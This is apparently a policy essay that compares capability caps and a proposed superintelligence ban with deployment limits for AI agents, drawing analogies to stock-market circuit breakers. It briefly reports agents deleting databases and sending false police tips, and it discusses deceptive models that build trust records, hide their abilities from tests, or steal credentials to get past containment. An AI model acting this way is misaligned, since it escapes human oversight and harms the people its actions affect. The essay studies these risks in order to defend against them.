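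People who expect superintelligence to be uncontrollable consider a modest slowdown far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to 85, when the driver needs to stop. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so great.

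Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement with China. If that failed, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead. He and Amodei disagree partly about how long safety research will take. If it takes another year, one country's lead might cover most of that time. Lifland expects it to take many years, which is longer than any country's lead.

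### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It has not become law and is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

The bill would permanently prohibit any AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary from Sanders and Casar, also covered systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks. The summary's wording would clearly cover Karnofsky's human-level AIs, but a ban on systems that exceed human ability might not.

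The superintelligence ban proposed by Casar and Sanders would also pause development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

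The bill prohibits superintelligence and also systems with any of six "precursor" characteristics, because a ban on finished superintelligence alone would come too late if such a system could resist enforcement. The characteristics include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans and modify their own functions.

This part of the bill may cover much more than its sponsors intend. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors say current models can automate research and hack into computers. By their own description, the bill would outlaw systems that companies already use. Deception is an even broader test, since a simple poker program can bluff.

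Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. That would come closer to addressing people's worries about an intelligence explosion, but the term needs a definition too. Reason notes that the original bill uses it once without defining it. Amodei describes activities ranging from using AI to make chips calculate more efficiently to letting models build their successors without human involvement. A ban that covered the chip work would stop routine engineering, but a ban only on building successors without human involvement might let a company comply by keeping one employee nominally involved.

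### The European Union's mixed rules

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It classifies these models first by capability but allows other considerations. Under Article 51, as published by ai-act-law.eu, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", and it is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The 100-billion-parameter model described earlier would be just below that threshold.

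The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission must consider. The first four, as given in Prighter's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, all describe the model: its number of parameters, training data, training computation, and kinds of input and output.

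The later criteria include how a model is deployed. The European Commission's *Recital 111* mentions the model's autonomy and scalability, the tools it can use, and how many business and end users it has. In its guidance on AI agents, the Commission says that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive". A fairly weak model could therefore qualify if thousands of businesses depended on it.

However, the compute route is easier to apply. A developer can calculate whether training its model took more than 10²⁵ operations, and if so, the presumption applies automatically. For a weaker model with a huge number of users, the Commission has to notice the problem and make a decision. The annex also groups autonomy and access to tools with evaluations of the model's capabilities, so it treats them largely as features of the model rather than choices by the company using it.

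Once a model qualifies, its developer can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to meet its duties. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider the model's propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways, and its affordances, as well as its capabilities. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives lawlessness and unreliable performance as examples of propensities, and the ability to evade human oversight as an example of a capability.

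This account of danger is much fuller than a compute threshold, but the threshold largely determines who has to use it. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) says that its safety chapter applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and not to AI systems. The bank in the opening example could run its account-freezing program without consulting the code, though other laws might apply.

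### How well would the limits hold?

Computation becomes a worse measure of ability as methods improve. In the persuasion experiments described earlier, for example, an update to GPT-4o increased persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in training computation did. Toh and Jain would therefore use computation only to set a minimum level of scrutiny, and rely mainly on tests of dangerous abilities.

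Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. After four years, a developer would need 1/81 as much. To block a model that now needs 10²⁷ operations, the agency would have to lower its cap to about 1.2 × 10²⁵. If chips also became ten times faster, about 120 of them could do in four months the work that once took 100,000 chips the same time. Inspectors can find a datacentre with 100,000 chips, but 120 would fit in an ordinary office building.

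Distillation makes the problem worse, since a small model can learn from a large model's answers using a fraction of the compute. Aguirre's rules also count the compute used to train the large model, but this only helps if the developer discloses where the answers came from. A developer who secretly collects answers from a competitor's model online could report a much smaller total.

A model can also become more capable after training if it does more computation for each answer, as OpenAI's o3 did. The EU's 10²⁵ threshold covers only training computation, so it misses this gain. Aguirre's caps include computation during use, and the running total generally carries over when one AI output is used to produce the next. But the count restarts when a person significantly changes the input, so developers would have a strong incentive to call every small edit significant.

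Defenders of capability limits can accept most of this. Aguirre expects the caps to become harder to maintain and perhaps irrelevant, but he thinks they would buy valuable time. Small models usually catch up with the leading models of a year or two ago, and many of the worst fears are about systems more capable than today's best. Cheap models found known flaws in FreeBSD, but that doesn't show that small models could match a superintelligence. If nobody had trained the large model, the small one would also have nothing to learn from.

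This reply is convincing if researchers or governments can use the extra time well. If they can't, the limits would only postpone the same problem, and by then more people could build a dangerous system on ordinary hardware. One country can't solve this alone, because developers could move elsewhere, as Aguirre acknowledges.

### Harms these limits would miss

If the deployment view is right, many dangerous systems would fall below all of these limits. The Slammer worm and Knight Capital's trading program needed no training, so a compute cap wouldn't have covered them. A missile system that launches automatically after a false alarm could kill millions without having any of the bill's six precursor characteristics.

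Capability limits also do little about models that already exist. If every company stopped training tomorrow, Claude Haiku 4.5 could still send false tips to the police, and agents with overly broad permissions could still delete databases. Scammers could keep using the models they have. Limiting the number of advanced models could increase the shared dependence that Narayanan and Kapoor warn about.

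A pause in training could even increase some of these risks. It would free many chips, which companies might use to run more copies of their current models. The pause wouldn't limit the number of copies or what people let them do.

Limiting capability would probably reduce deployment harms somewhat, because people give more freedom to agents that work well, as the change to auto mode in Claude Code suggests. If models stopped improving, companies would have less reason to remove human approval from jobs that AI still does badly. But companies gave simple programs control of share trading and security updates long before AI agents existed.

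## Measures that limit deployment

Regulators have more experience limiting fast automated systems in share trading than in any other field. After the Flash Crash of 2010, American regulators limited how far a share's price could move within a few minutes and which orders a broker's computers could send to an exchange. They did not limit how intelligent the trading programs could be.

People who see deployment as the danger want limits on what an AI system may do, how fast it may act, how many copies may run and whose approval it needs. Since some systems will fail anyway, they also want hospitals, banks and governments to be able to cope.

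### Trading halts

From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved too sharply. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* explains the weakness of this rule. The pause began only after a trade at an extreme price, so one mistaken trade could trigger it. A newer system, called limit up-limit down, is meant to prevent the extreme trade in the first place. It has operated since April 2013 and works like this:

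1. A computer calculates the share's average price over the previous five minutes.
2. It sets a band around that average, usually 5%, 10% or 20% on either side.
3. Exchanges refuse to carry out trades at prices outside the band.
4. If the price doesn't move back within 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

Under a 5% price band, a share that has averaged $40 can trade only between $38 and $42. The band would block a sale for a penny, the price at which some shares sold in 2010.

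The band moves with the average, so a share can still lose half its value in an afternoon, but not in a second. This gives people some time to decide whether the lower price makes sense. Under a separate rule for the whole market, all share trading normally stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% or 13% in a day, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

The evidence on the price bands is mostly favorable. According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019), which made the bands permanent, when a share reached its limit, the episode ended in under five seconds, with no pause, more than 90% of the time. This suggests that most extreme moves are caused by momentary shortages of buyers or sellers. The SEC also cites research by its own economists that found less extreme short-lived volatility under the bands than under the earlier pauses.

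Two other SEC economists, Moise and Flaherty (2017), reported less favorable results in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*. They found that pauses became rarer for large companies' shares but more common for smaller ones, and that exchanges cancelled no fewer trades overall than under the earlier rule. The SEC replies that the study covers a period when the system sometimes started the day with an unrealistic reference price, and that pauses became less common after the exchanges fixed this.

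The system's worst day was 24 August 2015. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* recounts that other safeguards had delayed the start of trading in many shares on the New York Stock Exchange. Funds that held those shares were already trading, and without prices for the shares, the funds' own prices plunged, setting off 1,278 halts. Testing each safeguard alone would not have revealed that one could trigger another so many times. Since late 2017, trading in a paused share can't resume until its main exchange has held an auction to find a sensible price.

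Regulators also have to choose how tight to make the bands, since wide bands allow some bad trades and narrow ones interrupt honest trading. In 2019 the SEC halved the width of the bands for the first 15 minutes of the day, although the exchanges' data suggested that the number of shares reaching a limit in that period could rise from 1.3 to 5.5 a day. The SEC rejected a further proposed change in 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). Regulators are still adjusting limits on prices, which are easy to measure, so the first limits on AI agents will probably need a lot of correction too.

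### Checks before an order leaves

Trading halts protect the market from a faulty program, but they don't protect the firm running it. A second American rule, adopted in November 2010, therefore makes brokers check orders before they reach an exchange. The SEC's *Rule 15c3-5 — Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* explains that the checks must block orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or that look like mistakes. The broker must control the checks itself and review them every year, and its chief executive must certify them. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) adds that surveillance staff must get immediate reports of completed trades.

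This rule was already in force in 2012, but Knight Capital's account limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order. Firms still make similar mistakes. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, which supervises American brokers, describes firms that set unreasonable limits, exempt some types of order, or rely on another company's checks without understanding how they work.

A British case shows that a check can fail when the person it warns can dismiss it. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but accidentally created an order for $444 billion. The firm had "hard" blocks, which nobody could override, and "soft" blocks, which a trader could dismiss. According to the Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited*, the order produced 711 alerts in a single pop-up window that showed only 18 lines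 at a time. The trader was able to dismiss all 646 soft blocks without scrolling down to read them, and did so. No hard block covered the order's total value.

The hard blocks still stopped $255 billion of the order. The other $189 billion went to a program designed to sell it gradually over the rest of the day, and the firm sold only $1.4 billion of shares by mistake. The FCA, a British financial regulator, fined the firm almost £28 million. The automatic limits and the slow pace of selling seem to have prevented most of the damage, while the warnings that relied on a person's attention prevented none of it.

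### Equivalent limits for AI agents

An AI agent may write code, send emails and book flights within the same hour, so no single number describes its behaviour as well as a price describes a share. But a company can still count the agent's payments, deletions and messages, and decide in advance which to allow.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) presents the results of a meeting in Singapore, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report organises current practice in managing agents into ten principles, several of which directly limit deployment.

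The best-established measure is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task requires. A narrower access key would have stopped the agent that deleted PocketOS's database. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, starts with no network access and can edit only the files in its current workspace. Anthropic recommends restricting both file and network access, because an agent with unrestricted access to one can use it to escape the restriction on the other.

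Rate limits deal with speed. A limit of 20 file deletions an hour doesn't affect a normal job that deletes 15, but it stops a faulty agent that would have deleted 10,000 after the first 20. Companies can also limit the number of agents. One of Anthropic's products for running agents caps how many can run at once and how many layers of helpers they can create. If every agent can start ten helpers, allowing one layer instead of three cuts the maximum number of helpers from 1,110 to ten.

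Other practices make mistakes easier to repair. Google Cloud suggests grouping an agent's actions so that a person can undo them all at once. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions serves the same purpose. But a leaked password can't be made secret again, so companies need stricter limits on actions that can't be undone.

People also need to know which agent did what. The companion report recommends giving each agent its own identifier, with credentials that expire and that it can't pass on. If 500 agents share one login and one starts leaking data, the company may have to disconnect all 500 to stop the leak. With separate identities, it could disconnect only the one responsible. Separate identities are harder to arrange when agents create helpers that may exist for only a few seconds.

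An off switch should run on a separate system that the agent can't alter. It can also work in stages. A framework from IBM first slows a misbehaving agent, then cuts it off from sensitive resources, and shuts it down permanently only in critical cases.

Finally, a person can approve the most consequential steps. Singapore's guidelines call for approval when an action is high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, or crosses a boundary the user has set. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, requests approval before taking actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some risky tasks.

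These practices are much less settled than the trading rules. Least privilege comes from long experience in computer security, but limits on groups of agents are new, and the companion report describes its findings as exploratory. Most of the practices are also voluntary, whereas every American stock exchange must follow the price bands.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body certify how much autonomy an agent has. A developer would submit a working agent, along with evidence that it never exceeds a given level on their five-level autonomy scale. The body would run its own private tests and then issue a certificate stating the highest level at which the agent may operate. Other developers, and even other agents, could read the certificate before working with the agent.

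A certificate would apply only to one agent in one setting. A developer who added a tool that could change a database, for example, would have to renew the certificate, though a minor change might need only a quick review. This fits the deployment view, because the same model could have a level 4 certificate for sorting documents and a level 2 certificate for running a chemical plant.

The frequent renewals would be a serious burden, since companies often change their agents' tools and models. A certificate also wouldn't limit an agent's speed or the number of copies. A million level 3 agents could do more damage than one level 5 agent, so certificates would have to work alongside rate limits.

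### Making companies pay

Liability leaves the choice of limits to the company but makes it pay for the harm if those limits fail. Under ordinary American law, a victim usually has to show that the company was careless. In the appendices to Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes "strict, joint and several" liability for systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable. "Strict" means that the company pays even if it was careful. "Joint and several" means that a victim can recover the full amount from any company responsible. If an agent causes $50 million of harm and the firm using it can pay only $5 million, the victim can recover the other $45 million from the developer.

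Executives and board members would also be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and the worst cases could bring criminal penalties.

Aguirre would exempt from strict liability any system that is weak, narrow or passive, that was trained with much less computation than his caps allow, or that its developer can show is safe and controllable. A company could therefore qualify by removing just one of the three dangerous properties. To count as passive, a system would have to stay passive even after modest modification, so a tool that customers could easily turn into an agent wouldn't qualify.

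Because of these exemptions, strict liability would do little about simple systems. Knight Capital's program was weak and narrow, so only ordinary liability would apply to it. But Aguirre also proposes separate safety tiers, under which a system strong only in autonomy, such as a trading bot, might need official approval before use.

Liability also works poorly for the largest disasters. A company worth $10 billion can lose only $10 billion, even if it causes $10 trillion of harm, and a disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to sue. Liability gives companies a better incentive to prevent moderate harms, although Casper and Mindermann note that methods for pricing agents' failures and deciding who was responsible are still at an early stage.

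### Would the limits hold?

Human approval is probably the weakest of these measures in practice. Claude Code users approved nearly every request, and Citigroup's trader dismissed hundreds of warnings at once. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to deliberately tire reviewers out or show them innocent summaries of harmful actions, which could make approval even weaker.

When an agent asks for more approvals than a person can read properly, the usual remedy is to have it ask less often. If it makes 200 requests a day and software can safely handle 190, a person has time to read the other ten. But someone or something still has to pick out the right ten, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not know which of its actions are consequential. Hard limits avoid some of this difficulty. For example, a cap on total spending works even if nobody realises that a particular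 payment matters.

The companion report also suggests relaxing approval requirements as an agent builds a good record. This is sensible for an agent that is honest but unreliable. If it completes 1,000 tasks without a serious failure, its failure rate is probably below 0.3%, as long as future tasks resemble past ones. But the patient deceiver that MIRI describes would build a perfect record on purpose, so its record would not show that it is safe.

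Competition is also a problem, because agents that ask permission less often get more done, so a careful company may lose customers to a careless one. Common rules can prevent this. The stock exchanges run the price bands together through a committee, as the LULD Plan website explains, so none of them can attract traders by offering wider bands. Casper and Mindermann add that doubts about reliability and security are holding back the adoption of agents, so good limits could win customers. I find this convincing when the customer suffers from a failure, but much less so when a stranger does, as when Claude sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, who weren't Anthropic's customers.

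Rules in one country also can't stop someone from running an unrestricted agent in another. But a bank can refuse to deal with any agent that doesn't identify itself, wherever it runs, just as an exchange can refuse an order from any country.

Limits on customers' use don't cover what happens inside an AI company. Developers use their strongest models before releasing them, and they increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, including in safety tests. Casper and Mindermann warn that staff may then struggle to understand how the supervision works. In principle, least privilege and rate limits work just as well in a laboratory as in a bank, and the liability Aguirre proposes would cover training and operating a system as well as selling it. But compliance is hard to check, because a regulator would need access to the company's internal systems, which is close to what people who want to limit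 capability are asking for.

The most serious objection is that a sufficiently capable system could get around all of these limits. The software that enforces permissions has flaws. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded against AISI's simulated network, so a company shouldn't assume that ordinary permission settings would contain a similar model that was trying to escape.

Defenders of limits reply that several barriers are better than one. If three barriers each stop 90% of escape attempts, and their failures are independent, only one attempt in 1,000 gets past them all. But a clever system would look for a single way through all three, such as an administrator's password that opens every barrier. Once it had stolen that password, the second and third barriers would add nothing. Trading halts are poor evidence that limits would hold against such a system, because the programs they stopped weren't trying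 to disable them.

The companion report acknowledges that its measures are for agents that are malfunctioning, misused or under an attacker's control, not for agents that work exactly as engineered but pursue the wrong goals. MIRI worries most about this second kind of agent. Limits could be useful even against these agents while they are still clumsy. A blocked attempt to reach a forbidden server leaves a record, which may be the first sign that something is wrong with the model.

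### Preparing for failure

If some limits are bound to fail, the damage depends partly on what other defences a faulty or hostile system meets. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put resilience at the centre of AI policy. By this they mean acting before a shock to make harm from it less likely and less severe. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which helps whether the customer got the design from an AI, a textbook or a colleague.

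Narayanan and Kapoor divide resilience policies into four groups, and think three of them would help however AI develops. These three include protecting democratic institutions, funding research on risks, building early warning systems, requiring companies to report incidents, and protecting whistleblowers. The fourth group includes releasing models openly and having several competing regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue this group cautiously, because they accept that its policies could make a superintelligence harder to control.

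### Comparing the measures

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the evidence so far, and some of them could change quickly as models improve.

| Measure | Help if capability is the danger | Help if deployment is the danger | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on computation | A lot, until better methods get around them | Little | Lost benefits, and international inspection |
| Ban on superintelligence | A lot, if every major country enforces it | Very little | Lost benefits, and a definition that may catch ordinary AI |
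| Capability tests that trigger safeguards | Some, unless a model hides its ability | Some, by showing which models need tighter limits | Testing and delay |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Some, by keeping strong models out of reckless hands | Some, because thieves can't run unrestricted copies | Security staff, and slower research |
| Least privilege and isolation | Some, until a system can break out | A lot | Less convenient agents |
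| Limits on speed, spending and copies | Little to some, for the same reason | A lot | Slower work, and unnecessary halts |
| Independent off switch | Some, if people notice the danger in time | A lot, if it acts automatically | Interrupted services |
| Human approval | Little, if people can't judge the plan | Some, if requests are few | Staff time |
| Undo functions and backups | Little, since a hostile system could attack them | A lot, for actions that people can reverse | Storage and delays |
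| Agent identity and records | Some, mostly by revealing early misbehaviour | Some, by making faults quicker to trace | Administration and loss of privacy |
| Autonomy certificates | Little | Some | Repeated testing |
| Aguirre's strict liability | Some, by discouraging the riskiest systems | Some, but not for weak or narrow systems | Fewer useful products |
| Incident reporting and whistleblower protection | Some | A lot | Fairly small |
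| Screening, varied suppliers and backup services | Some, especially in the early stages of a takeover | A lot | Duplicate systems that may sit unused |
| Open release of strong models | Harmful | Mixed: more variety, but easier misuse | Nobody can withdraw a released model |

Several measures help whether the danger comes from intelligence or from speed, scale and autonomy. Least privilege, isolation and an independent off switch limit ordinary accidents and make escape harder for any system that can't yet defeat them. Protecting model weights keeps strong models away from people who would remove the limits. Incident reports would give both sides better evidence about which danger is growing. Screening and backup services reduce the damage from both clever attackers and stupid mistakes.

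People who expect an uncontrollable superintelligence will consider all of these measures inadequate without a cap on capability, while people who worry mainly about deployment may think a cap would sacrifice a lot without preventing most accidents. But neither group has much reason to oppose the measures that help whichever group is right, and most of those require little sacrifice compared with stopping AI development.

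The two sides conflict most directly over open release. Narayanan and Kapoor value it because it spreads power and lets more people work on defence, while people who fear superintelligence want as few copies of strong models as possible. A mistaken release is also harder to reverse than a mistaken cap on computation, because a government could lift the cap but couldn't recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.
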